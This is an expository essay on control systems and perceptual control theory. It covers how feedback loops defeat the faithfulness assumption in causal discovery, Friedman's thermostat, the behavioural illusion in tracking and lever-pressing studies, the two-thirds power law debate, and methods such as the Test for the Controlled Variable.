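These results matter for attempts to infer causes from observational data. The methods used represent causes as arrows in a graph, usually one without loops, and link the graph to the data with two assumptions. The first is the causal Markov condition, which Kennaway summarises as "no correlation without causation". The second is faithfulness, the converse assumption that causally connected variables are statistically dependent unless the graph itself implies that they are independent. The methods depend heavily on faithfulness, because without it a graph with arrows between every pair of variables would be compatible with any data.

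Everyone in the field accepts that faithfulness can fail. *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) gives the example of someone who exercises to burn calories, gets hungrier and eats the calories back. If the two effects are exactly equal, exercise is uncorrelated with net calories even though it affects them along two routes. The usual defence of assuming faithfulness is that such a match would be a fluke. If α is the strength of the direct route, and β and γ are the strengths of the two steps of the indirect one, the effects cancel only when α = −βγ. The combinations that satisfy this equation form a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible values. A surface has no volume, so a combination drawn at random from that space would almost never land on it.

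Kennaway answers that control systems are neither finely tuned nor rare. The integrating controller gives a correlation of zero at any positive k that lets the loop settle. Designers and natural selection have produced many such systems, precisely because they stop disturbances from having their usual effects. He concludes that no method that requires faithfulness applies to them, and that weakening the assumption will not help.

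Such a method can go badly wrong with the integrating controller. Suppose a program that assumes no loops and no hidden common causes receives unlimited data on the output (the handle), the input (the cursor) and the disturbance. The output and the input are independent, but they become dependent once the disturbance is known, because p − o = d. Under the program's assumptions, two independent variables that become dependent given a third must be separate causes of it, as rain and a sprinkler are of wet grass. The program would therefore report that the handle and the cursor cause the disturbance, which is the only variable that nothing in the loop affects. If it had less data and treated the 0.043 as zero, it would connect the handle to the disturbance and leave the cursor out.

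Weinberger reports that Zhang and Spirtes showed in 2008 that some failures of faithfulness are detectable because no graph fits the observed pattern of independence. They placed the thermostat in this group. But Weinberger points out that in their model the temperature has no influence on the thermostat, which makes it hard to see how the thermostat could control the temperature. In Kennaway's example a graph does fit, with the arrows reversed, so the failure is undetectable from the data. Kennaway says that in all his examples the data are faithful to some graph, but never to the right one. Outside knowledge can still expose the error. For example, nobody who had watched Powers's computer generate the disturbance would believe that the handle caused it.

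### Two timescales

Weinberger agrees with Kennaway that these failures are widespread and that the argument from flukes doesn't cover them, but he denies that they harm causal inference. His example is the governor on James Watt's steam engines. A spindle turns with the engine and swings a pair of weighted arms outwards. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close a valve, which lets in less steam and slows the engine again. A brief jolt to the workload changes the speed at once, and that change affects the speed at each later moment in turn. After, say, a hundred time steps, the speed is no longer correlated with the jolt, although an unbroken chain of causes leads from the jolt to the speed.

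Weinberger argues that the failure appears only when someone extends a model of the engine's momentary changes until the engine has settled. It can be avoided by using a dynamic model for the period when the speed is recovering and the jolt still affects it, and a separate equilibrium model for the settled engine, whose speed doesn't depend on past jolts. He would say that turning on an oven is not a cause of the long-run temperature in a room with a thermostat. He also suggests that such failures make causal knowledge possible, because if every small influence persisted, everything would depend on everything else.

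In an equilibrium model of the tracking task, the cursor depends on the reference alone, and the handle depends on the reference and the disturbance. The model has no arrow between handle and cursor, so their lack of correlation is consistent with it. By this standard, the program that connected the handle to the disturbance and left out the cursor had found the right links for slow changes. The model also correctly predicts what will happen if the disturbance grows or the subject chooses a new target. But it does not predict that the cursor will run off the screen when someone unplugs the handle. Predicting that requires the dynamic model, which cannot be recovered from slowly sampled data.

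Weinberger has thus shown that causal models of control systems can be sound when each model keeps to a single timescale. Kennaway's objection was to discovering such models from correlations, and much of it still holds. An investigator who does not know that a controller is present does not know which timescale the data belong to. The causal arrows can even change direction between timescales. In the governor, the engine's speed determines the angle of the arms from moment to moment. At equilibrium, the workload determines how much steam the engine needs, the steam determines the angle, and the angle determines the speed.

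Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, show that such reversals are common. They study perfect adaptation, in which a variable responds briefly to a lasting change in an outside influence and then returns to its original value. Their simplest case is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Widening the drain makes water leave faster, so the level falls, the pressure at the drain falls with it, and the outflow slows until it again equals the inflow. Once the bath has settled, the outflow does not depend on the size of the drain. The water level determines the pressure, which drives the outflow, but in data from settled baths with different drains and taps, the pattern of independence matches a graph that runs from outflow to pressure to level.

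Another of their models describes a viral infection. The immune response grows when the number of infected cells is above a threshold and shrinks when it is below, so the number returns to the threshold even after a lasting rise in the supply of cells for the virus to infect. In effect, the immune response is an integrating controller. Blom and Mooij suggest that the same process may explain why discovery programs applied to networks of signalling proteins have sometimes found arrows opposite to those that biologists expect. They mention measurement error as another possible explanation.

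They derive two graphs from the equations of a system, one showing which variables are independent at equilibrium and the other showing what lasting interventions will change. They also give conditions under which experimental data reveal perfect adaptation. This weakens Kennaway's claim that no extension of existing methods could handle such systems. However, the method needs either the equations or an experiment, which confirms that correlations alone are not enough.

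The bathtub raises a difficulty for Kennaway too. He distinguishes control systems from passive ones, such as a ball in a bowl, partly because a passive system stays displaced under a steady push. But a bath's outflow returns all the way to its original rate even while the disturbance lasts, and no one would say that the bath spends energy to keep it there. If a variable doesn't respond to a lasting influence, an observer has reason to suspect control, but still has to look for an action that opposes the influence and the energy that drives that action.

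### Intervening on a controlled variable

Experiments usually settle causal questions that correlations can't. But Kennaway explains that it is hard to intervene on a controlled variable because the system opposes the change. The experimenter either has to overpower the system or fails to set the variable.

Overpowering a control system puts it in an unusual state. If someone holds the input of Kennaway's integrating controller 5 units above its reference, the output keeps falling by 500 units per second. A human subject would reach the end of the handle's travel almost at once, or decide that the equipment was broken. Kennaway doubts that such observations reveal much about normal operation. That may be too pessimistic, since the rate at which the output changes gives k directly if the controller is as simple as his. However, an experimenter cannot assume that an animal will keep behaving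 the same way when its actions have no effect.

A gentler intervention becomes one more disturbance. Kennaway's example is a candle next to a room thermostat. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and the flame keeps the air around the sensor 3 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The furnace cuts back until the sensor reads 20 again, which leaves the rest of the room at 17. Someone who did not know about the thermostat would find that lighting a candle cools a room. If they then discovered the furnace and noticed that it burns less when the candle is lit, they might start looking for the device by which the furnace detects candles, but there isn't one. The thermostat senses only its own temperature, so it responds in the same way to a candle, a crowd of people or a warm day.

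Random assignment doesn't remove the problem. Powers's disturbances were random, so their tiny correlation with the cursor didn't come from a hidden common cause. It correctly reflected the small effect that a disturbance has while somebody is opposing it, but not the large effect that it would have otherwise. Randomising the output has similar limits. If a passenger nudges the accelerator at random, the car's speed hardly changes, because the driver's foot compensates. To randomise the pedal's whole position, the passenger must get the driver to take her foot off it, and the pedal's position will then correlate with speed.

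### Friedman's thermostat

Economists met this problem before anyone had formalised faithfulness. Weinberger traces it to a 1966 study of British monetary policy by A. A. Walters, but it is usually named after Milton Friedman. In his Wall Street Journal column *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), Friedman praised the Federal Reserve for keeping prices stable since the late 1980s. The main disturbance was a swing in the velocity of money, which is total spending divided by the stock of money. Velocity rose to nearly 20 per cent above its trend by 1997 and was back on trend by 2003. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Friedman says the Fed held money growth to 3.2 per cent a year while velocity was rising and raised it to 7.5 per cent while velocity was falling.

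Inflation is the controlled variable, money growth is the output and velocity is the disturbance. If the Fed offsets changes in velocity well, inflation will have little correlation with money growth, and a careless economist may conclude that money has no effect on prices. The economist Nick Rowe gave the argument its best-known form, which The American Prospect reprinted in part. He used the driver on the hilly road and added a passenger who knows nothing about cars and could easily conclude that neither the pedal nor the hills affect speed.

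Information Transfer Economics (2017), a blog, objected that Rowe's argument is not logically valid. The argument is sound if it is meant only to show that a missing correlation doesn't prove the pedal useless. It would be invalid as evidence that the pedal works, since a pedal with no connection to the engine would also be uncorrelated with speed. To learn whether the pedal works, the passenger needs some further fact, such as what happens when the driver's foot slips.

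In monetary policy, it is hard to show that the Fed is cancelling real disturbances. Velocity is total spending divided by the stock of money. If money had no effect on spending, faster money growth would automatically lower measured velocity, and the two would move in opposite directions just as they do when the Fed cancels a real disturbance. Powers could rule out the equivalent possibility because his computer generated the disturbance independently of the handle. Friedman's figures fit a skilful central bank, but they would also fit one with no influence on spending. Telling the two apart requires a change in money growth that the Fed did not make in response to velocity.

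## When does a stimulus–response law describe the environment and not the organism?

When control is good and changes are slow, the output settles close to (r − d)/F, as the solution of the loop showed. The organism's gain G does not appear in this expression. An experimenter who varies the disturbance and records the output will therefore find a regular relation with a slope of −1/F, where F is a property of the environment.

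In the cursor example, a subject with a gain of 30 responds to a disturbance of 10 by moving the handle to −9.68. A subject twice as sensitive to error would move it to −9.84, less than 2 per cent further. But if the experimenter changes the apparatus so that each unit of handle movement shifts the cursor by two units, the handle settles at −4.92, about half as far.

Powers uses the term "behavioural illusion" for mistaking such a relation for a property of the organism. In an open loop, the output is f(d), where d is the disturbance and the function f belongs to the organism. In a closed loop with high gain, the output is g⁻¹(r − d), where g is the function, straight or curved, by which the output affects the controlled variable. The two equations have the same form apart from a constant and a sign, so a plot of responses against stimuli cannot show whether the loop was open or closed.

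The extent of the illusion depends on the loop gain. The table shows where the handle settles for a disturbance of 10, with F = 1 and r = 0 at the start.

| Loop gain L | Handle | Handle if G doubles | Handle if F doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.91 | −1.67 | −0.83 |
| 1 | −5.00 | −6.67 | −3.33 |
| 3 | −7.50 | −8.57 | −4.29 |
| 30 | −9.68 | −9.84 | −4.92 |

A small percentage change in G changes the output by 1/(1 + L) of that percentage. The same percentage change in F changes the output by L/(1 + L) of that percentage, in the opposite direction. When the loop gain L is 0.1, the response depends mostly on the organism. When L is 1, it depends equally on the organism and the environment, and when L is 30, it depends almost entirely on the environment.

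Even then, the law contains some information about the organism. The reference value r sets the output when there is no disturbance, and F is the feedback factor for whichever variable the organism controls. A driver keeping her fuel flow steady would hold the pedal still on the same hills where another driver moves it to keep her speed steady. So the relation between hills and pedal position shows something about what each driver wants, but very little about how sensitive she is to error.

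### A bird following a bug

Powers gives the example of a bird whose eyes don't move in its head. When somebody moves a bug across its line of sight, the bird turns its head to follow. The usual explanation is that the bug's position determines where its image falls on the retina, the image excites the sensory nerves, and the nervous system makes the muscles turn the head by just the right amount.

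Powers points out that this explanation contradicts itself. If the head follows the bug well, the image stays almost still on the retina. The supposed cause of the turning then hardly varies, even though the turning is large and closely matches the bug's movement.

In the closed-loop account, the position of the image is the controlled variable. Turning the head one degree moves the image as far as moving the bug one degree the other way, so the feedback factor has size 1. If the bug is 31 degrees to one side and the bird's gain is 30, the head turns 30 degrees and the image ends up one degree off centre. If the bird tires and its gain drops to 15, the head still turns 29 degrees. The bird's nerves and muscles may respond nonlinearly and change over time, but a plot of head angle against bug angle will be nearly straight because the geometry relating the two angles to the image's position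 is linear.

Powers reports no measurements of birds, so this shows what the equations imply without testing them. His fourth tracking experiment is the test.

### A curved link between handle and cursor

In that experiment, Powers programmed the computer to put a cubic function between the handle and its effect on the cursor:

g(o) = A·o + B·o³

He chose A and B so that the effect per unit of handle position was three times as large at the edges of the screen as at the centre. The subject still had to hold the cursor steady against a slow random disturbance, d. If the cursor stays steady, the handle position, o, must satisfy A·o + B·o³ = −d, whatever the subject's own function is.

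Suppose that A is 1, B is 2 and the handle can move from −1 to 1. At full travel the handle cancels a disturbance of 3. Cancelling half of that takes 73 per cent of the travel, and cancelling a sixth takes 39 per cent. A graph of handle against disturbance is therefore steep in the middle and flatter towards the ends. This bend comes from a line of the computer program, but a psychologist who saw only the graph might well conclude that the subject's nervous system responds less and less to each further increase in the stimulus.

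A practised subject's handle positions lay close to the calculated inverse. The cursor deviated by about 2 per cent of full scale, the same as with a linear link, and most subjects noticed no difference between the tasks, so they are unlikely to have learned a new response for the new apparatus.

Powers then chose constants that reversed the slope of the link near the centre, so that pushing the handle up there moved the cursor down. Feedback in that region is positive, so no one can hold a steady position in it. The function 2o³ − o, for example, has its reversed slope between −0.41 and 0.41. As a slowly changing disturbance requires the handle to push the cursor further down, the subject can lower the handle smoothly only to 0.41. Beyond that point, the nearest position with the required effect is at about −0.82, so the handle has to jump. Powers's subjects skipped across the region as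 quickly as they could. Most noticed something odd this time, and a few complained that the handle was broken, but they then performed as well as anyone else. Outside the region, their handle positions again followed the inverse of the link.

Powers's simulated subject behaved the same way whether he gave it a linear or a nonlinear function from error to output. This is the most direct evidence for the illusion, because he changed the "organism" itself and the apparent law stayed the same. However, the disturbances were slow, which matters a great deal, as later examples show.

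### Lever pressing for food

Powers believed that the illusion had affected whole fields of research, and he chose operant conditioning as an example. In a fixed-ratio schedule, a rat gets one pellet of food for every n presses of a lever. Powers treats the rate at which pellets arrive as the controlled variable, so the feedback factor is 1/n. With no other source of food, the high-gain solution is:

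o = n·r

If the experimenter doubles n, the number of presses per pellet, the rat should press twice as fast and get food at the same rate r as before. Powers says that experimenters know this effect from training animals to press at very high rates. He also predicts that if someone drops free pellets into the dish at a rate d, pressing should fall to n(r − d) and stop when d reaches r. One observation gives r, and these predictions follow from it.

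The press rate cannot keep rising in proportion to the ratio, because the loop gain is G/n and every increase in the ratio weakens the loop. The high-gain formula leaves out this effect. With a limited gain, the rat presses at a rate of G·r·n/(n + G). The table uses a reference r of 6 pellets a minute and a gain G of 20 extra presses for each missing pellet.

| Presses per pellet, n | Presses a minute, if o = n·r | Presses a minute, G = 20 | Pellets a minute, G = 20 |
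|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 600 | 100 | 1.0 |

Data from real animals depart from proportionality in the same direction, and by more at high ratios. Behavioural economists plot the food an animal earns against the number of presses required for each pellet. Intake typically falls slowly at low ratios and steeply at high ones. Pressing rises less than proportionally, peaks and then declines, and at very high ratios animals pause for long stretches or give up. A controller with limited gain accounts for the falling intake and the levelling off of pressing, but not for the decline, because a larger shortage of food should always produce more pressing. Powers allows in a footnote that excessive effort on extreme schedules would introduce a disturbance. This may be right, but unless somebody measures the effect of effort separately, one could use it to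 explain away any failed prediction.

There is also a problem at low ratios, where the prediction does best, because a rat that does not control its food supply at all could press at the same rates. Such a rat might always be either pressing, at two presses a second, or eating, which takes ten seconds a pellet. At a ratio of n, it would make n presses every 10 + n/2 seconds. For ratios of 1, 10 and 100, this comes to 5.7, 40 and 100 presses a minute, exactly as in the table. Free pellets don't distinguish this rat from a rat that does control its food supply either. It has to spend time eating them, so its pressing also falls in proportion to the free food and stops when a free pellet arrives every ten seconds.

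Average rates of pressing therefore don't show that a rat controls its food supply, even where they fit Powers's equation. The rat's speed once it has started pressing would be better evidence, since the busy rat always presses at the same speed. It would also be good evidence of control if a rat stopped at a stable daily intake with plenty of time left to earn more.

The same ambiguity affects the extinction burst, the rise in responding that often follows when an experimenter stops the food. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, count it as evidence for perceptual control theory, because a larger error drives more action, and they say that reinforcement theories do not predict it. When the food stops, the feedback factor falls to zero and the controller in the table speeds up to 120 presses a minute. But the busy rat does too, because it no longer stops to eat.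 The simple loop would also keep pressing at that rate for as long as the food was missing, whereas real animals eventually stop. To explain this, the theory needs an additional process. Mansell and Carey describe one candidate, reorganisation, in which failing control systems change by trial and error.

### The speed of a moving hand

A hand that draws a curve slows down in the tight bends. Lacquaniti and colleagues gave this observation a formula in 1983:

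v ∝ κ^(−1/3)

Here v is the speed along the path and κ is the curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the path at that point. Researchers who use angular speed instead get an exponent of two-thirds, hence the common name "two-thirds power law". Fraser, Di Luca and Cook (2025), in *Biological kinematics*, list reports of the law in walking, eye movements, speech, monkeys' drawings and crawling insects, but find no consensus about where it comes from. Some researchers look for its origin in how the brain plans movements, and others in the mechanics of muscles and joints.

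Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, defend a different answer that they had published the year before. They argue that the law follows from the way researchers calculate speed and curvature, and says nothing about how the body produces movement. Let x′ and y′ be the two components of the hand's velocity, x″ and y″ those of its acceleration, and D the size of x′y″ − x″y′. The standard formula for curvature is κ = D/v³, which can be rearranged and put into logarithms:

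log v = −⅓ log κ + ⅓ log D

The equation relating speed v, curvature κ and D holds for anything that moves along a curve. Researchers usually fit a line to log v against log κ and leave out D. According to Marken and Shaffer, the true slope is always −⅓, and leaving out D adds a bias that depends on how closely D is related to curvature. They conclude that the method of analysis determines the result.

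Zago and colleagues, and separately Taylor, published replies. According to Marken and Shaffer, both objected that D is not a separate influence on speed, because it is calculated from the speed. They were right. Suppose a movement follows v ∝ κ^(−β), where β can be any number. Since D = κv³, D is then proportional to κ^(1 − 3β), and leaving it out adds a "bias" of (1 − 3β)/3 to −⅓. The sum is −β, the movement's original exponent. A car on cruise control takes every bend at the same speed, so its β is 0, and it satisfies the identity as exactly as a drawing hand does. The identity therefore holds whatever the exponent is. It doesn't explain why the exponent is close to −⅓ when animals move, but only restates that puzzle as the question of why D should be almost unrelated to curvature.

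Marken and Shaffer answer that a regression may include predictors that are related to each other. This is true, but it doesn't make the identity an explanation. Zago, Lacquaniti and Gomez-Marin, in *The speed–curvature power law in Drosophila larval locomotion* (2016), had already pointed out that even on a fixed path, speed could vary in infinitely many ways. Measured exponents do vary. Fraser and colleagues note that the exponent for those larvae was closer to one-quarter. *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory-guided trajectories* (2025) found that when people drew complex shapes from memory without seeing their hands, speed fell more steeply with curvature than the law predicts, and levelled off where the curves were shallow.

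The two sides also disagreed over a test that could not have settled the dispute. Zago and colleagues computed curvature with other formulas, got the same exponents, and took this as evidence against an artefact. Marken and Shaffer repeated the test with one of these formulas, which divides the rate at which the path's direction changes by the speed, and attributed the result to how regression divides up shared variance. But this formula is algebraically identical to the standard one, so the exponent could not have changed.

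Noise and data processing give better grounds for doubting the law. In *Noise and the Two-Thirds Power Law* (2005), Maoz, Portugaly and colleagues showed that pure random noise obeys it. Fraser and colleagues describe a related simulation of an ellipse traced at constant speed, where the exponent should be zero. Adding random errors of about 2 millimetres to the positions produced an exponent of roughly one-third under the usual analysis. A common smoothing filter can have the same effect on constant-speed data. In such cases the law describes the recording and its processing, not the organism or its environment. An exponent of one-third is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism, even though the algebra doesn't force it.

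Marken and Shaffer's reply also includes an experiment, which is more convincing than their algebra. For 30 seconds, a person used a mouse to move a cursor in an ellipse while the computer added a smooth random disturbance to the cursor's position. The exponent was 0.3 for the cursor's path but 0.05 for the mouse's, and curvature explained only 1 per cent of the variance in the mouse's speed. The law therefore held for the result the person was controlling and not for the hand movements that produced it, which is hard to explain if every instance of the law comes from the mechanics of the arm. Marken and Shaffer also built a control model whose mouse movements correlated at 0.998 with the person's.

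However, a controller that keeps a cursor close to a moving reference doesn't explain why the reference slows down in the bends. Marken and Shaffer concede this when they accept Taylor's suggestion that control of some perception probably accounts for the law. In a 1992 study by Viviani and Stucchi, people adjusted a moving spot until its speed looked uniform, and they chose exponents close to one-third. Marken and Shaffer suggest that people may be controlling a perceived speed of this kind, which would keep D roughly constant. If so, the power law would show which variable the organism controls, and it would be odd to call it an illusion.

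The law also seems to depend on the speed of the movement. Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin (2021), in *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, built an arm that runs on layers of control loops designed by Powers. Its curved movements followed the power law only at the highest speed tested, although nobody had programmed a speed profile. Similarly, Fraser and colleagues report that people follow the law inconsistently when they draw ellipses at a comfortable pace of about one a second, but reliably at about one and a half a second. This is probably because a control loop can't reproduce every detail of its reference at high speed. Its lags smooth the movement until little more than a sine wave at the basic frequency remains in each direction, and two sine waves of the same frequency trace an ellipse with D exactly constant. On this reading, the law appears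 when control begins to fall short, and it reflects the dynamics of the arm and its controllers.

Drugs provide a further test because they change the organism but not the task. Fraser and colleagues cite studies in which the exponent shifted in healthy people who took haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, and in people with Parkinson's disease before they had taken their medication. They caution that flawed analysis may have affected such findings. But if better methods confirm the shifts, the exponent cannot depend on the environment and the algebra alone.

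### Recovering the organism's own function

Fast disturbances reveal the organism's own properties in the cursor task too. The table gives the size of the handle's swings as a fraction of the disturbance's, using the loop from earlier sections, which has a time constant of 3.1 seconds before it is closed.

| Swings of the disturbance per second | Handle, G = 30 | Handle, G = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
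| 2 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Doubling the gain makes almost no difference to the response to slow swings but nearly doubles the response to fast ones, because the handle has too little time to cancel a fast disturbance and the error stays large. (A real hand, with its delays, would struggle well before ten swings a second.) Powers kept to slow disturbances and left the faster range to engineering psychologists, who he thought wanted to get the most out of a machine and had little interest in the person. But the person's own function shows up most clearly in the faster range.

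Even at slow speeds, an investigator can sometimes recover G, though not by simply comparing input with output. Suppose that the subject's output includes some random variation n of its own, so that o = −G·p + n when the reference is zero. The environment's equation is still p = F·o + d. If n and d are unrelated, the slope of the best straight line from cursor to handle is:

(F·var(n) − G·var(d)) / (F²·var(n) + var(d))

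When the subject produces no random variation, the slope is −G, which correctly measures her sensitivity. When there is no disturbance, the slope is 1/F, which depends on the environment and not on her sensitivity. Most recordings lie between these two cases. In the earlier example, the subject had a gain of 30, and her errors in reading the cursor varied a tenth as much as the disturbance. The slope would be −2.1, so she would seem 14 times less sensitive than she is.

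Engineers have the reverse problem when they study a furnace or chemical reactor that they can't run without its controller. They usually know the controller and want to find F. If disturbances cause nearly all the variation in their records, the slope from output to controlled variable comes out as −1/G, the negative inverse of the controller, instead of F.

Researchers who study human balance want to measure how strongly a person corrects a lean. Here the body's own weight and height count as part of the environment. If a person weighs 70 kilograms and her centre of mass is 92 centimetres above her ankles, gravity tips her forward with about 11 newton-metres of torque for every degree of lean. Suppose she responds with 15 newton-metres of ankle torque per degree, plus some random variation. While she sways slowly and nobody pushes her, her ankle torque must match the torque from gravity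 almost exactly, or she would speed up and fall. A graph of ankle torque against lean therefore has a slope of 11. The slope would still be 11 if she responded with 20 newton-metres per degree, so in quiet standing it depends on her weight and height, not on how strongly she corrects a lean.

Now suppose someone pushes her forward with a steady torque of 4 newton-metres. She settles at a lean of one degree, where her 15 newton-metres balance the push and gravity together. Dividing the change in her torque by the change in her lean gives 15 newton-metres per degree, the strength of her own response.

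The general method is to add a known disturbance and look only at the parts of the input and output that vary with it. In the cursor task, a known disturbance of 10 moves the handle by −9.68 and the cursor by 0.32 on average, and the ratio of the unrounded values is −30. The subject's random variation averages out because it is unrelated to the added signal, and so do unrecorded disturbances, which made ordinary regression fail in Kennaway's simulation. Balance researchers apply the method by tilting the floor, moving the visual surroundings or pulling at the waist in a chosen pattern. The researchers calculate the ratio separately for each frequency in the pattern because nerves and muscles take time to respond.

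The better the control, the more readings it takes to estimate the gain. With the misreading subject, estimating a gain of 30 to within about 10 per cent takes around 960 independent readings, because the known disturbance hardly moves the cursor. A gain of 3 would take 16. A stronger disturbance would help, but someone who expects a hard push while standing may stiffen up and respond differently from usual.

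The ratio of response to input also means little if the experimenter measures the wrong input. When the floor tilts under a person, the angle at her ankles changes at once, but her lean from the vertical does not. Dividing her torque by her lean gives the strength of her response only if lean is what she senses and corrects.

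## How can an observer find out what is being controlled?

Watching someone is often not enough to find out what they are controlling, even when everything relevant is visible. Powers devised a demonstration in which two people each put a pen through one loop of a knotted rubber band and move the pens on a whiteboard. One of them, the volunteer, has been secretly told to keep the knot over a dot. Whenever the other person moves, the volunteer has to move about as far in the opposite direction, so the two pens draw mirror-image scribbles.

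In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a 32-second video of this and asked them to guess the instruction.

| Study | Viewers new to the demonstration | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. University open days | 102 | 0 |
| 2. Online survey | 203 | 26 (13%) |
| 3. Open day, told to watch the knot | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| 3. Open day, told to watch the volunteer's pen | 39 | 4 (10%) |

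Viewers thought that the volunteer was drawing a horse, a map of Crete or two boxing kangaroos, or was copying or opposing the other person. Willett and colleagues call this mistake control blindness, and they found it in 94 per cent of the answers in the first study and 84 per cent in the second. Most viewers accepted the right answer once they heard it. In the second study, 68 per cent rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for likelihood. (For the first study the paper gives 75 per cent, but the count printed beside it, 87 people, would be 85 per cent of the sample.)

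The third study tested whether viewers had been looking in the wrong place. Its result suggests that looking at the knot is not enough, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because the groups were small and the people told to watch the knot reported watching the pen nearly as much (4.3 on a ten-point scale, against 4.8 for the knot).

Willett and colleagues also built a model with two control loops, one for the knot's horizontal distance from the dot and one for its vertical distance. They used the other person's pen movements, taken from the video, to disturb the knot. The model's pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the volunteer's and produced nearly the same scribble, although the model had no information about the other pen and no instruction to draw anything. Controlling the knot is therefore enough to produce the mirroring.

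However, a volunteer who deliberately mirrored the other pen would have drawn much the same picture, so the good fit doesn't rule out "do the opposite". Only the instruction does, and an observer who didn't know the instruction would have to change the situation. *More Mind Readings* (Marken, 2001) describes a version of the demonstration in which the experimenter swaps one of the bands for one with a different stretch. If the volunteer's band is twice as stiff as the other, a volunteer who is keeping the knot still needs to move only half as far, while one who is mirroring would move just as far as before.

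### The steps of the Test

*Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) describes an online demonstration in which three cars trail a red one around a screen. One of them adjusts its position to stay behind the red car, while the other two happen to be moving along the same path. All three look equally purposeful until the viewer uses the mouse to push the red car off its path, and then only the first car goes after it.

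The Test for the Controlled Variable is a procedure that uses this kind of interference. Marken takes its core from the psychologist Philip Runkel, and Powers adds the check in step 5.

1. Guess a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Work out how far a disturbance would move that variable if the system did nothing about it, and apply the disturbance.
3. Measure how far the variable actually moves. If it moves about as far as expected, go back to step 1.
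4. If it moves much less, find the action that cancelled the rest.
5. Stop the system from sensing the variable, and check that control fails.
6. Repeat with other disturbances, including some that should affect rival variables differently.

Suppose a passenger guesses that the driver from the first section is controlling the car's speed. A hill that should slow the car by 21 miles an hour slows it by 1, and the passenger sees the pedal go down by 4 millimetres. If the pedal had not moved, the passenger would have needed another explanation, such as cruise control.

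The passenger cannot tell from the hill whether the driver is controlling the true speed or the speedometer reading, because the two rise and fall together on any hill. To find out, the passenger needs a disturbance that affects only one of them, such as the speedometer fault from the first section. When that fault occurs, the driver brings the needle back to 60 and lets the true speed drop, so she is controlling the reading.

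Marken points out that the Test reverses the usual aim of an experiment, because it succeeds when the disturbance has little or no effect. A disturbance can also have no effect because it was too weak, or because something has fixed the variable in place, so steps 2 and 4 are essential. If the disturbance has its full effect, the observer can reject that variable, but Marken accepts that the system may still be controlling a different one.

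The observer's imagination limits what the Test can find. Powers illustrated this with a game, which Marken also describes. A subject arranges four coins to satisfy a condition she keeps secret. The experimenter changes the arrangement, and she either corrects it or says that there is no error. The experimenter has solved the game when he can make three changes that she will correct and three that she won't. If her condition is "two heads and two tails", she never corrects a change that only moves the coins around, which baffles an experimenter who can think only of spatial patterns.

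Even an experimenter with the right kind of guess has to choose his changes carefully. If he turns a tail into a head, someone who wants exactly two heads would correct the arrangement, but so would someone who wants at most two. He can distinguish the two conditions only by turning over a head, because only the person who wants exactly two would correct the resulting one head and three tails.

### Four cursors and one handle

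In the tracking experiments described so far, Powers told his subjects where to keep the cursor. In his second experiment, he asked them to hold it in "some other position" of their own choosing. He measured that position with no disturbance, then switched the disturbance on. Control was as good as before, so neither the apparatus nor the experimenter set the reference value.

In the third experiment, subjects moved the cursor in a slow rhythmic pattern. With no disturbance, the handle moved in the same pattern as the cursor, and an onlooker would naturally have described the behaviour as a rhythmic hand movement. When the disturbance began, the cursor still moved rhythmically but the handle moved irregularly, because the hand now had to both produce the pattern and cancel the disturbance. Powers judged the patterns by eye and did not test which of their features, such as timing or size,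 his subjects were keeping constant.

The fifth experiment had four cursors side by side, each with its own random disturbance. One handle moved all four, with the first and third going one way and the second and fourth going the other:

C1 = o + d1, C2 = −o + d2, C3 = o + d3, C4 = −o + d4

In an earlier experiment, the subject picked one cursor and held it steady. In the sixth experiment, Powers asked subjects to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of a single cursor. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. They then found they could keep an odd and an even cursor level with each other, keep three cursors in a straight line, or hold constant the angle formed by three cursors.

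The table shows what perfect control would look like at a moment when the four disturbances are 10, 4, −6 and 2.

| What the subject controls | Handle | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 at zero | −10 | 0 | 14 | −16 | 12 |
| C2 at zero | 4 | 14 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| C1 level with C4 | −4 | 6 | 8 | −10 | 6 |
| C1, C2 and C3 in a line | 1 | 11 | 3 | −5 | 1 |

The handle moves every cursor in every row, so seeing that an action affects a variable does not show that the person controls it. Powers counts 16 aspects of the display that a person could hold steady, though only one at a time, because the handle can move in only one dimension. Because the apparatus is the same for all 16, he concludes that the person must determine which one is controlled.

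To identify it from the recordings, Powers calculated a stability factor, S, for each candidate. He first worked out how much the candidate would vary if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated. For a single cursor, this expected variance is the variance of the handle's effect plus the variance of the disturbance. He then compared it with the observed variance. A formula that follows his rules is:

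S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

S is zero if the handle's movements are unrelated to the disturbance, negative if they oppose it and positive if they add to it. If the handle's effect and the disturbance have equal variance and their correlation is −c, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/√(1 − c). A correlation of −0.96 gives an S of −4, and −0.99 gives −9.

Powers reports values of S from −4 to −9 for controlled cursors. Uncontrolled cursors ranged from −1 to +1 on short runs and came close to 0 on ten-minute runs. The +1 is puzzling because this formula cannot give more than about 0.3 for a sum of two influences, so he may have rounded loosely or calculated S a little differently. Short runs are unreliable because the disturbances change slowly. One minute contains only about 24 independent values, so unrelated movements can match by chance.

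S also depends on which variable the observer tests. Suppose a subject keeps C1 and C4 level with each other, and the disturbances all vary equally. An observer who tests only single cursors will find that S is 0 for C2 and C3 but about −0.7 for C1 and C4. This is because C1 and C4 each follow the average of their two disturbances, which varies less than either disturbance alone. The observer might conclude that the subject is controlling C1 rather badly, but testing the difference between C1 and C4 would give a strongly negative S. An intermediate value of S is therefore a reason to look for a related variable that is more stable.

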